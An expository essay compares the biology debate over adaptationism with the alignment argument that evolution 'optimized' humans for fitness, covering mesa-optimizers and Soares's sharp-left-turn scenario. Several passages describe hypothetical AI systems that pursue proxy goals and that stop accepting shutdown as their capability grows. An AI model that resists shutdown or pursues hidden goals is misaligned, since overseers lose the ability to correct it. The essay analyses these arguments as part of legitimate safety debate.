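# The adaptationism debate and the claim that evolution optimized humans for fitness

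## The basic terms of natural selection and of machine training

Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, often draw an analogy with human evolution. They argue that evolution optimized humans for fitness (roughly, for leaving descendants), yet humans use contraception, so an AI system may also not want what its developers trained it for. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known version, with the example of people who decide not to have children.

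The argument starts from a claim that biologists dispute. Some hold that natural selection drives organisms towards maximizing some definite quantity. Others doubt that any such quantity exists, or think that many traits arose in other ways. If the doubters are right, the phrase "what evolution optimized humans for" may not refer to anything, in which case nobody can say how far human wants have departed from it. The dispute is usually called the adaptationism debate, after the view (or research habit) of explaining the traits of organisms mainly as products of natural selection.

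### Variants, selection and fitness

Members of a species differ from one another, and offspring tend to inherit some of these differences, which biologists call heritable variation. Much of this variation is genetic. A gene can exist in several versions, called alleles, or gene variants. An allele's frequency is its share of all the copies of that gene in the population. New alleles arise by mutation, a change in the DNA that happens whether or not it will be useful to its carrier.

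Natural selection occurs when heritable differences affect survival and reproduction. In Darwin's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and so leave more young, who also have long legs. Over many generations, long legs spread. In 1978 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to three conditions: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Some philosophers use "natural selection" for only the third condition, while others use it for the whole cycle. The second sense is the relevant one for the argument about AI, which concerns what many rounds of selection produced.

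Fitness quantifies the third condition. A variant's absolute fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring per carrier over a full life cycle. For example, suppose an organism reproduces asexually, breeds once and then dies. Carriers of variant A leave 3 surviving offspring each, carriers of variant B leave 4, and the population begins with 900 carriers of A and 100 of B.

| Generation | Number of A | Number of B | Share of B | Average offspring per individual |
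|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 10.0% | 3.10 |
| 1 | 2,700 | 400 | 12.9% | 3.13 |
| 2 | 8,100 | 1,600 | 16.5% | 3.16 |
| 3 | 24,300 | 6,400 | 20.8% | 3.21 |

Variant B makes up 66% of the population by generation 10 and 97% by generation 20. Variant A becomes a small minority even though its numbers triple every generation.

No real population can keep tripling for long, so geneticists mostly work with relative fitness, which leaves growth out. They set one variant's fitness at 1 and express the others as multiples of it. Here A has relative fitness 1 and B has 4/3. A variant's share in the next generation is its present share times its relative fitness, divided by the population's average relative fitness. For B in the first generation this gives 0.10 × 1.333 / 1.033, or 12.9%, as in the table. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why there are so many definitions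 of fitness in models* that relative fitness does not show whether the population as a whole is thriving. If A left 0.3 offspring and B left 0.4, the shares in the table would be the same even though the species would be heading for extinction.

The table also leaves out luck. Fitness is an expected value, so the first carrier of a very beneficial new allele can still die young. The geneticist J.B.S. Haldane calculated that in a large population of stable size, a new mutation with a small advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of escaping early extinction. With a 1% advantage, about 98 in 100 such mutations disappear.

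The strength of this kind of chance (genetic drift) depends on the effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population, breeding by simple rules, in which drift would be as strong as in the real one. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* explains that effective population size and the strength of selection together determine how well selection can spread favourable mutations and remove harmful ones. The effective size is usually smaller than the head count. Waples (2024), in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, attributes most of the difference to individuals varying more in their number of offspring than chance alone would produce.

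A further complication for the claim that evolution optimized for fitness is that biologists measure fitness in several ways, which can give conflicting results. Smith and colleagues compare lifetime offspring with the growth rate of a lineage. Suppose one type gives birth at a rate of 0.2 per month and dies at a rate of 0.1 per month. It leaves 2 offspring per lifetime on average, and its population grows at 0.1 per month. A second type that breeds and dies twice as fast also leaves 2 offspring per lifetime, but its population grows at 0.2 per month. The two are equally fit by the first measure, but the faster type will take over after a disaster that kills much of the population and leaves room to expand.

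### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

Counting only an animal's own offspring misses the effects of helping relatives, which the biologist W.D. Hamilton brought into the theory in 1964. An allele that makes its carrier help a relative can spread even when the carrier has fewer offspring as a result, because the relative may well carry the same allele. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours the helping trait when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to share the helper's alleles. For full siblings, *r* is about one half.

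Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, estimate the terms of Hamilton's rule for a small bird that they and their colleagues have studied in a valley near Sheffield since 1994. Most nests fail, mainly because of predators. Some of the birds that lose a brood too late in the season to start another feed the chicks of a different pair, usually one that includes a relative.

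Each helper raised a male chick's chance of joining the breeding population by 6.2 percentage points. The researchers counted only males because most young females leave the area. An average brood has 8.9 fledglings, 53% of them male, so one helper adds about 0.292 male recruits. Multiplying that by the average relatedness of helper to brood, which was only 0.16, gives a benefit of 0.0467. Helpers also take over some of the father's work, which makes him more likely to survive and breed again and adds another 0.0012. But helping cut the helper's chance of surviving to the next season by an estimated 0.23. Multiplying that by the 0.26 male recruits a pair can expect in a year, and by a male's relatedness of 0.48 to the young in his own nest, gives a loss of 0.0287. The total benefit of 0.0479 is about two thirds larger than the loss.

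Both the cost and the benefit in this calculation are uncertain. Helpers survived better than birds that could have helped but didn't (0.56 against 0.24). Hatchwell and colleagues judged that the non-helpers were weaker to begin with, and they estimated the cost at 0.23 by assuming that birds with no relative to help were the same mixture of weak and strong as birds that had the chance. At the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for a helper's contribution, each helper adds 0.11 recruits rather than 0.292, the total benefit falls to about 0.019, and the inequality fails. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* argues more generally that comparing estimates of *rb* and *c* does not really test the rule, because field studies of this kind typically start from a behaviour that is already present, and so presumably already favoured. The tit study is better taken as an illustration of how to calculate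 the rule's terms than as proof of the rule.

Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, distinguishes inclusive fitness from the related idea of Hamilton's rule. Hamilton's rule gives the condition for a trait to become more common in a population through selection. Inclusive fitness, as Hamilton defined it, is a property of a single organism. It counts the adult offspring the organism produces, excluding any part due to help or harm from others, and adds the organism's own effects on the offspring of others, each weighted by relatedness. A chick that survives only because a helper fed it counts towards the helper's inclusive fitness, weighted by their relatedness, and not towards its parents'. This works only if biologists can split every animal's reproductive success into separate contributions that add up. Birch grants the critics that this is unlikely to be exactly true in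 real populations, but he thinks it comes close enough when selection is weak in a particular way.

Several biologists in Hamilton's tradition go further and call inclusive fitness the "design objective" of social adaptation, meaning the goal of all such adaptation. This is about as close as biology comes to the opening premise of the argument about AI. Hubinger and colleagues refer to the same quantity when they write that evolution, to a first approximation, selects organisms for their inclusive genetic fitness.

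### Networks, objectives and rewards

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers representing, for example, a sentence or the pixels of a picture. It passes them through layers of simple arithmetic and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each possible next word. Its output for a given input depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that multiply the signals passing from layer to layer. Large language models have billions of weights. Developers choose a training objective, a quantity that measures how well the network is doing, and use an algorithm to search for weights that score well instead of setting them by hand.

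The usual algorithm is gradient descent. In a network with a single weight *w*, the output might be the input multiplied by *w*. If the developers want an output of 6 for an input of 2 and begin with *w* = 1, the output is 2, the error is 4, and the loss, which here is the square of the error, is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss, meaning how fast it changes as *w* changes. At this point the slope is −16, so a small increase in *w* will lower the loss. The algorithm multiplies the size of the slope by a small number, here 0.05, and increases *w* by the result, 0.8, to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss 5.76. A second step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring *w* closer to 3, where the loss is zero. With billions of weights, the algorithm also follows this procedure, calculating a slope for every weight and adjusting them all at once. In the first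 stage of training a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicted the next fragment of a text.

For many tasks, nobody can supply the right output for every input, so developers use reinforcement learning. The system acts, for example in a game or a conversation, and a scoring program, a human rater or another network assigns the result a number called the reward. The training procedure changes the weights to make actions that led to high reward more probable. The training objective is the expected return, the total reward the system would collect on average.

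The word "reward" is a bit misleading because it suggests something the recipient wants. In training, reward is a number used to calculate new weights, and a network can learn to produce highly rewarded actions without representing the reward at all. In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to find its way through mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in the training mazes are red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things collect the same reward. Only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would show which agent the training had produced.

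### Two senses of "optimizer"

People use the word "optimizer" loosely to mean any process that tends to raise or lower some quantity. In a stricter sense, it means a system that represents a goal and searches for ways to reach it.

Hubinger and colleagues adopt a version of the strict sense. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether something qualifies therefore depends on its inner workings, not on its behaviour alone. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably because its designer optimized it to do so, but is not an optimizer because it runs no search itself.

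On Hubinger and colleagues' account, most organisms are more like the bottle cap than its designer. Plants, for example, carry out routines that selection has favoured, without trying to achieve anything. Long-tailed tits may be similar. They recognize kin by calls they learn while growing up, and a rule such as "feed chicks near a familiar call" could satisfy Hamilton's inequality on average without any bird representing *r*, *b* or *c*. Human brains do appear to search through plans, so Hubinger and colleagues count humans as optimizers, whose objectives need not match the one for which evolution selected them.

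Gradient descent meets the strict definition, since programmers write the loss into the code and the algorithm uses it at every step. Natural selection is harder to classify. In the table above, it raised average offspring from 3.10 to 3.21 in three generations and would eventually raise the average to nearly 4, so in that example it is an optimizer in the loose sense (whether it raises fitness in general is disputed). But no allele, wolf or population contains a record of average fitness that anything uses to compare alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues still treat evolution as an optimizer, though they say in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy to hold up to intense scrutiny. The weaker reading of "evolution optimized humans for fitness" is that differences in reproduction shaped human bodies and brains in a way that tended to raise some measure of fitness. The stronger reading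 is that fitness played the same role in human evolution as a written loss function plays in training a network, and the table is not evidence for that.

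## The argument that evolution produced misaligned humans

### Organisms that execute adaptations

The argument about AI takes its central observation from evolutionary psychology, the study of the human mind as a product of natural selection. In 1992 John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of the field, wrote that individual organisms are best thought of as executing adaptations rather than maximizing fitness. An adaptation is a trait that exists because natural selection favoured it for some effect it had. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their explanation that selection cannot "see" an individual in a specific situation and fit its behaviour accordingly. A taste for sugar spread because people who had it tended to leave more descendants. Those descendants have the same taste whether or not sugar now helps them reproduce. The anthropologist Donald Symons made a similar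 point against colleagues who tested evolutionary explanations of behaviour by counting people's children.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known proponents of the argument about AI, took up the idea in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). He pointed out that sugar and fat were scarce and valuable 50,000 years ago, and that a scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than any food our ancestors could find. If taste buds worked to maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to prefer lettuce to ice cream. Their tastes don't change in this way, even though eating too much chocolate may leave them with fewer children.

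Yudkowsky compares a taste bud to a screwdriver. The screwdriver's designer had a purpose in mind, but the screwdriver contains no trace of it and won't change shape to fit a different screw. Taste buds had no designer. He describes "evolution did it" as shorthand for a very long history in which one ancestor after another liked sugar, ate an apple and reproduced. The 2007 post's argument therefore requires only that past selection shaped human tastes and that those tastes persist in a changed world. It does not require evolution to have had an objective. The post does not mention AI.

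### The premises and two readings of the conclusion

The argument about AI needs more than this. It has three premises and two inferences:

1. Evolution optimized humans for one thing, inclusive fitness (the objective premise).
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive fitness (the mismatch premise).
3. So optimizing a mind for an objective does not by itself give the mind that objective. In the usual phrase, outer optimization does not instil its objective.
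4. Training an AI system resembles natural selection in the respects that matter (the similarity premise).
5. So an AI system will probably have goals that differ from its training objective.

Step 3 is a claim that something does not always happen, so one counterexample is enough to establish it. But humans are a counterexample only if the first two premises are both true. If evolution did not optimize humans for anything, the human case shows only that evolved minds want various things, which nobody disputes. If humans do pursue fitness, even indirectly, the optimization may have worked.

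Step 5 contains the word "probably", but we can't tell how probable something is from one example. A collapsed bridge proves that bridges can collapse, but to predict that another will, an engineer has to know why the first one fell and whether the second has the same weakness.

The argument has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the human case shows that selection can produce minds whose goals differ from the criterion of selection. This requires only a loose similarity between evolution and training, namely that both select minds by their results. On the strong reading, the human case shows that a large and dangerous difference should be expected by default. This requires that whatever caused the human mismatch also operates in AI training. It also requires reasons to think that the resulting difference would be large and would endanger people, since an AI system could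 differ from its training objective in a harmless way.

### Why selection might produce proxies

Hubinger and colleagues gave the argument much of its current vocabulary. They call a process that searches for a good system the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses the base objective. If the system it finds also runs a search, they call that system a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word they gloss as "below") and its goal the mesa-objective. In machine learning, the base optimizer is usually gradient descent, and the mesa-optimizer would be a trained network that searches through plans. In their biological example, evolution is the base optimizer, inclusive fitness is the base objective, and human brains are the mesa-optimizers. The inner alignment problem is their name for the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Earlier writers had called mesa-optimizers "optimization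 daemons". Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace that term, partly because it came out of discussions about humans and evolution and made the systems sound like people.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses a toy model to explain why evolution would produce brains that search. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidate policies, or ways of behaving. The base optimizer has *P* bits available, and the environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Building a system that can do *x* bits of search itself uses *f*(*x*) bits, and the base optimizer divides the remaining bits among the *N* situations. The total optimization applied to each situation is then (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

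As an invented example, suppose that *P* is 1,000, each bit of search takes 50 bits to build, and no system can manage more than 20 bits of search. With 10 kinds of situation, each fixed routine gets 100 bits of tuning, while a system built entirely for search can apply only 20. With 100 kinds of situation, each fixed routine gets only 10 bits, but search still provides 20 because the system can direct all of it at the situation it is in. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this is why plants, whose behaviour evolution has to tune directly, behave so simply, and humans do well in places their ancestors never saw. They admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions.

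A brain that searches for plans needs an objective for choosing among them, and Hubinger and colleagues offer several reasons why that objective might differ from the base objective. One is that the base optimizer selects systems only by how well their behaviour scores on the base objective, whatever goal produces that behaviour. If two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, as with the agents that sought red things or doors in the maze example, the base optimizer has no basis for selecting one over the other.

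Hubinger and colleagues also point out that acting on a direct concern for fitness would take a lot of reasoning. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child born disliking pain has a reason to avoid the injury without working this out. Food, company and sex are similar. Early humans could recognize them easily, and pursuing them usually led to survival and children. Hubinger and colleagues call such substitutes proxies. On this account, evolution favoured people who wanted things that tended to raise fitness, so people did not have to work out how their actions affected it.

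Another reason for the human mismatch applies less to AI systems. Early humans could not observe DNA or see how their actions affected its spread, so a brain that aimed at genetic fitness would have needed an inborn model of genetics, which the genome would have had to specify along with the rest of the brain. A desire for food needs no such model, since hunger and taste are already among the brain's inputs. But an AI system may be able to learn about its training objective from its data, so this cause of the human mismatch may be absent from AI training. That is a problem for the strong reading but not for the weak one.

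Hubinger and colleagues claim little more than the weak reading. In the footnote where they doubt that the analogy would survive intense scrutiny, they also call it evocative and, "to some extent, an existence proof". They accept the objective premise only as a first approximation, and say that humans "tend not to" place explicit value on the frequency of their alleles. Their case for expecting misaligned AI systems rests on the reasons above, which would still apply if the example from biology were a bad one. But those reasons were hypotheses in 2019. The researchers report no experiments, and say that nobody at the time had a complete theory of when a mesa-optimizer would acquire the wrong goal.

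### From one case to a default

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, will kill everyone. Its sixteenth point gives the strong reading of the argument, that training hard on an exact loss function does not create a representation of that function which the system then pursues in new settings. His evidence is that humans, "the only case we know about", do not explicitly pursue inclusive fitness. He considers this enough to dismiss whole categories of AI safety proposals.

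Yudkowsky's argument needs all three premises, and he asserts the first without the qualifications that Hubinger and colleagues attach. He writes that our ancestors were "optimized very strictly around this one thing and nothing else". He also calls reproductive fitness an outer loss function, which goes well beyond the 2007 post, where "evolution did it" was shorthand for a history of who reproduced. He gives no biological argument for treating fitness this way.

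Yudkowsky expects some readers to challenge the similarity premise by saying that gradient descent differs from natural selection in how much information it can pass into the system it shapes. He answers that these readers are relying on cases in which no general intelligence emerged and neglecting the one case in which it did. This is a fair warning against ignoring the human example, but it does not settle what humans are an example of. A commenter on a related post by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares asked whether raising a child also counts as a real case of developing an intelligence. If it does, there are billions of cases, and many of those children come to share much of what their parents tried to teach them.

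In addition to the example of human evolution, Yudkowsky says there seem to be deep theoretical reasons for the same thing to happen again, because the first solutions that a limited search finds will behave well without sharing the objective. Hubinger and colleagues give an informal argument for something similar. A system that pursues proxies only has to predict how its actions will affect them, while a system that pursues the base objective also has to predict how the proxies contribute to that objective. A search that improves a system in small steps will therefore tend to find the simpler, proxy-pursuing system first. However, they allow that the system might then become better aligned as training continues. The strong reading requires that this not happen, or that the system become dangerously capable first.

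Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Ice cream is again the main example in its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". Yudkowsky had used it in 2007 to show that a taste can outlive its usefulness. In the book, they add that the results of a process like evolution are hard to predict. Our ancestors needed energy-rich food, but people ended up with complicated preferences, such as liking ice cream much more frozen than melted. Someone who knew only what our ancestors needed would have had trouble guessing this.

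The chapter then applies the pattern to AI. Using gradient descent to train a helpful assistant might produce internal mechanisms that steer it towards cheerful replies from users and away from angry ones. While the assistant's options are limited, it will get cheerful replies by being helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that with greater abilities, it could invent interactions that satisfy those mechanisms better than any cheerful user does, much as people invented ice cream. This supports the strong reading only if the invented thing is very different from the original. Some critics think ice cream is not very different, because it is sweet and fatty, like foods our ancestors valued, and hardly anyone devotes their life to eating as much of it as possible.

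The chapter's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 4*, addresses further objections, including that many people want children. In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people compete much harder for promotions and university places than for chances to donate to sperm or egg banks, which have to pay their donors. They add that most tyrants did not use their power to have thousands of children.

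They also propose a thought experiment in which a safe treatment replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery. The child's personality stays the same, but the child becomes immune to disease and lives longer in good health. They expect that most parents would eventually accept the treatment, which would show that parents care about their children and not about the DNA. Unlike the evidence from sperm banks, which is about how people behave now, this is a prediction about a technology that doesn't exist. Other writers dispute the mismatch premise altogether because humans have become far more numerous than any other ape.

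Yudkowsky and Soares support the similarity premise by pointing to how little developers know about the systems they train. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they say that developers are in the position of natural selection rather than an engineer, because developers push a system towards certain behaviour without knowing which internal structures will produce it. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* instead compares developers to breeders, because developers choose the training environment much as breeders choose the conditions in which dogs or cattle live.

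Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and training differ, but argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that the differences make matters worse. Selection had to build a whole brain from a small genome, which favoured simple solutions. The simplest way to make someone look like a good friend may have been to make them a real one. Gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly conversation without producing real friendliness. This makes AI systems less likely to resemble humans, but it does not show that they will be further from their training objective than humans are from fitness. The strong reading depends on that second claim, or something close to it.

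### The sharp left turn

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument from which goals an AI system will have to what happens to those goals as the system becomes more capable. Soares named the scenario the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). LessWrong's *Sharp Left Turn* defines it as a scenario in which a system's capabilities carry over to many new domains during training, but the properties that had kept it aligned do not.

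Soares's main analogy again comes from evolution. Apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. They cannot reason about anything as abstract as inclusive fitness. Humans can, but they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of fitness when they gained that ability, and they went on to invent condoms. Meanwhile, their abilities had spread far beyond the problems their ancestors faced. People reached the Moon, for example, without generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering.

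Steps 1 to 5 could all be true without this claim. An AI system's goals might differ from its training objective in ways that show up early, when developers can still correct them. Or its abilities and its good behaviour might fail together in unfamiliar settings, leaving the system confused rather than dangerous. Soares's argument requires that the abilities survive the change of setting and the good behaviour does not. He also expects this to happen after a period in which everything seemed fine. He imagines a company that has trained its systems to follow instructions, accept being shut down and answer moral questions correctly, and has concluded that alignment is easy. Then the systems become much more capable, and the training against wishful thinking still works but the training to accept shutdown no longer does.

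In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues from human history that many of the assumptions keeping an AI system aligned could fail at about the same time after a rapid gain in ability. By his rough dates, farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and even farming did not immediately separate human behaviour from fitness. They separated near the end of that period, when many new technologies appeared quickly, including contraception, and people reflected more on themselves and were shaped more by culture.

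Yudkowsky and Soares argue that experience corrects errors in ability but puts no comparable pressure on goals. A hunter who misjudges how far a spear will fly goes hungry, whatever he wants the meat for. Many different tasks therefore push a learner towards the same accurate beliefs and methods of reasoning. But someone who loves sweetness for its own sake and someone who seeks it only for the calories will behave alike where fruit is the only sweet food, so nothing there will correct either of them. Soares describes good reasoning as a well that capable systems tend to slide into, while their goals remain a "free parameter". He adds that sliding in makes the problem worse, because a system that reasons well will see that being shut down would prevent it from achieving almost any goal.

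*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, describes the human case as a shift that people brought about themselves. Humans could generate ideas, select the better ones and build on them, a method that works as well in biology as in physics. It also filled the world with things like video games, hormonal birth control and ice cream, which were not available when human desires evolved. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, one speaker applies this to parental love, saying that its connection with inclusive fitness has weakened in industrial societies, where people have more ways to put their families' well-being first without having more descendants.

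Soares's claim is hard to test in advance. He says that a language model's success at moral questions would not count against it. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, he argues, but we can't infer from this whether a more intelligent chimpanzee would replace hunger with calculations of fitness. He concedes that sceptics are likely to remain sceptical until it is too late, because people already have most of the advance evidence he expects. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and perhaps so could seeing AI systems pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn.

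The same commenter who asked about raising children also questioned whether the skills in Soares's well have to arrive together. Thinking accurately about science may have one common structure, and pursuing goals consistently, including by resisting shutdown, may have another. An AI system could learn the first long before the second. The commenter compares the assumption that they arrive together to the reasoning of someone before the industrial revolution who believes that matter and energy are at bottom the same, and so expects that people who can harness vast amounts of energy will soon be able to create vast amounts of matter. The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow, because one gram of matter is equivalent to roughly a day's output from a large power station.

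In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope disputes the comparison with human history. He argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals when they became able to pass on large amounts of knowledge to one another. Language models already absorb human knowledge on a large scale, so he sees no reason to expect the same jump again. Other critics hold that alignment generalizes further than capabilities do. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* traces part of this disagreement to different assumptions about how much an AI system will learn on its own and how much under supervision. Contraception spread far too quickly for natural selection to respond, whereas developers can retrain a system whose behaviour changes, as long as they notice in time and still control it.

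## Adaptationism and the spandrels argument

Yudkowsky's statement that evolution optimized our ancestors for one thing and nothing else gives natural selection more credit than many biologists would. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by Lewontin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, is the best-known attack on giving selection too much credit. Gould and Lewontin criticized their English and American colleagues for "faith in the power of natural selection as an optimizing agent". They agreed with Darwin that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution, but they objected that biologists admitted other mechanisms in principle and then explained actual animals as though selection had arranged every part.

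### The cathedral and Dr Pangloss

The great dome of San Marco, the cathedral in Venice, rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space below the dome, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels has a mosaic of an evangelist in the wide upper part and, beneath him, a man representing a biblical river who pours water into the narrow tip. Any dome on four arches leaves such spaces, and the artists made use of them. The mosaics fit so well, however, that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces to hold them.

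Gould and Lewontin compared biologists who get this order backwards to Dr Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that noses exist to carry spectacles. Pangloss even justifies his syphilis, because the voyage that brought it to Europe also brought chocolate. Gould and Lewontin thought these biologists explained flaws in much the same way. If a part seemed badly designed, the biologists called it a trade-off for a better design elsewhere in the body, so no flaw could count against the idea that selection had produced the best available whole.

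In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, Mayr (1983), one of the century's most influential evolutionary biologists, agreed with much of the criticism but called the comparison with Pangloss highly misleading. Pangloss's optimism relied on a benevolent creator, who would have had no reason to make anything imperfect. Darwin claimed only that selection tends to make a species as perfect as its local competitors, or slightly more so. The native species of New Zealand met that standard until plants and animals from elsewhere began to displace them. In Mayr's view, few living evolutionists believed that selection produces perfection, so Gould and Lewontin were "breaking in open doors". Mayr thus defends biologists against the charge of Panglossian optimism by arguing that selection achieves much less than strict optimization.

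The philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked the San Marco example in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Architects call the curved triangles in San Marco pendentives, and builders have other ways to bridge the corners under a dome. Dennett argued that the builders of San Marco chose pendentives largely because they make good surfaces for mosaics. If he is right, San Marco is a poor example of a spandrel, because the spaces were made for the pictures. But the biological argument doesn't depend on this example and requires only that some traits arose as byproducts.

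Dennett also defended adaptationist thinking as a kind of reverse engineering, taking a device apart and asking what each piece is for. Engineers who study a rival firm's machine assume at first that a thick wire is thick for a reason. They may decide later that the factory had run out of thin wire, but they would have learned little by starting from that assumption. The analogy is a good argument for asking about a trait's function early, but it gives less support for concluding that the trait has one, because the engineers already know that somebody designed the machine.

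Dennett went further and wrote that adaptationist thinking in biology "is not optional". In *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (2001), Godfrey-Smith replies that claims of this sort have a terrible record. In 1790 Immanuel Kant called it absurd to hope that a future Newton would explain even a blade of grass by natural laws without design, but Darwin published his explanation less than seventy years later.

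### Explanations that cannot fail

Gould and Lewontin also objected that when one adaptive explanation failed, biologists usually proposed another. Biologists once thought that the zigzag edges of some clam shells strengthened the shell, and later that they kept out large particles. They first explained horns and antlers as weapons against predators, and later as signals in contests between males. Gould and Lewontin allowed that the newer explanations might all be right, but asked why these failures never led anyone to wonder whether the feature was for anything.

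Their main example is an experiment by David Barash on mountain bluebirds. While the male was away looking for food, Barash put a stuffed male near the nest and counted how often the returning male attacked the model and his own mate. He did this at two nests, once before the female laid eggs and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The males were most aggressive the first time. By the third trial they attacked the model less and hardly attacked their mates at all. Barash concluded that selection had made males guard against infidelity when it could still reduce the number of offspring they fathered.

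But the males might have learned that the model was harmless. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that Barash could have checked this by showing the model for the first time to males whose mates had already laid. When another team repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, the males did not attack their mates at any stage. The team then suggested that replacement mates might be scarcer for eastern bluebirds, so a male that drove his mate away would risk not finding another. This made both results consistent with evolutionary theory, and the team presumed that the results of any careful study would be too. Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory is if no careful study can contradict it.

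Mayr answered that scientists in every field try another hypothesis when one fails. Researchers studying how birds navigate, for example, tested the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn as possible cues. He added that biologists can show that selection would favour a feature, but can probably never prove that it arose by chance. He concluded that they should try adaptive explanations first and attribute a feature to chance only when those fail.

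The comparison with navigation is weaker than it looks. Migrating birds reach their destination, so they must have some method of finding it, but it is disputed whether the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* had a function that explains their size. A museum in Boston suggested that the animal used them to get up after lying down. Gould and Lewontin did not doubt that it used them for something, but its ancestors had longer front legs, and the reduction may have been a side effect of growing a larger head and hind legs. Mayr's point about proof also applies mainly to chance, and side effects of growth can be easier to test.

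### Alternatives to adaptation

Brain size provides such a test. Among adults of a single warm-blooded species, the brain typically grows in proportion to body size raised to a power between 0.2 and 0.4. With a power of 0.35, an animal twice the size of another has a brain about 27% larger. Several biologists, at one time including Gould, looked for an advantage in this relationship. But in an experiment on mice, selection for body size alone changed brain size with a power of 0.35, so the usual relationship appears without selection for brain size. Gould and Lewontin did accept an adaptive explanation for the higher power of 0.66 found when comparing different vertebrate species, because it recurs across such a wide range of animals.

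"The Spandrels of San Marco" lists five alternatives to direct adaptation, including correlated growth of this kind and genetic drift. Drift can spread an allele that has no advantage, and sometimes even one that does harm.

Gould and Lewontin also described how selection can spread a trait without improving an animal's design. Suppose a mutation doubles the number of eggs an animal lays, but the food supply supports no more young than before. The mutation will spread because its carriers produce a larger share of the eggs, yet the extra young die and the animals are no better suited to their surroundings. They also described good design arising without selection in corals and sponges, where genetically identical parts of one colony can grow into different shapes that each suit the local current, because the current affects how they grow.

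Selection may also produce several equally good solutions to one problem. On windy, rocky coasts in the West Indies, the land snail *Cerion* nearly always has a thick, white, squat shell. It has at least two ways of becoming white, two of becoming thick and three of becoming squat, and all 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. Gould and Lewontin saw no point in asking why one combination is better for one island, since the differences between islands are probably due to history. In the remaining alternative, which San Marco illustrates, a part that arose for other reasons later acquires a use.

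Mayr replied that all these alternatives ultimately depend on natural selection, so they belong to a properly conducted adaptationist programme. This is a fair description of the snails, but it is wrong about drift, which Gould and Lewontin listed as involving no selection. It also blurs the distinction between traits that selection favoured and traits that changed through correlated growth. Selection for large bodies explains why the mice had larger brains, but it would be a mistake to infer that large brains helped those mice to reproduce.

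### Spandrels, exaptations and vestigial traits

Biologists now use "spandrel" for a trait that arose as a byproduct of other traits and not because selection favoured it. In 1982, Gould and the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba introduced a related word, "exaptation", for a trait that is useful now but did not evolve for its present use. Such a trait may have evolved for a different use or begun as a byproduct.

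| Term | Why the trait arose | Its use now | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Selection favoured it for some effect | Usually still has that effect | Valves in the veins, which stop blood flowing backwards |
| Spandrel | It came with other traits | None, or one it acquired later | The red colour of blood |
| Exaptation | Selection favoured it for a different effect, or it was a byproduct | A new use | Feathers, which probably kept animals warm before any of them flew |
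| Vestigial trait | Selection favoured it in an ancestor | It has lost its original use | The remains of eyes in blind cave fish |

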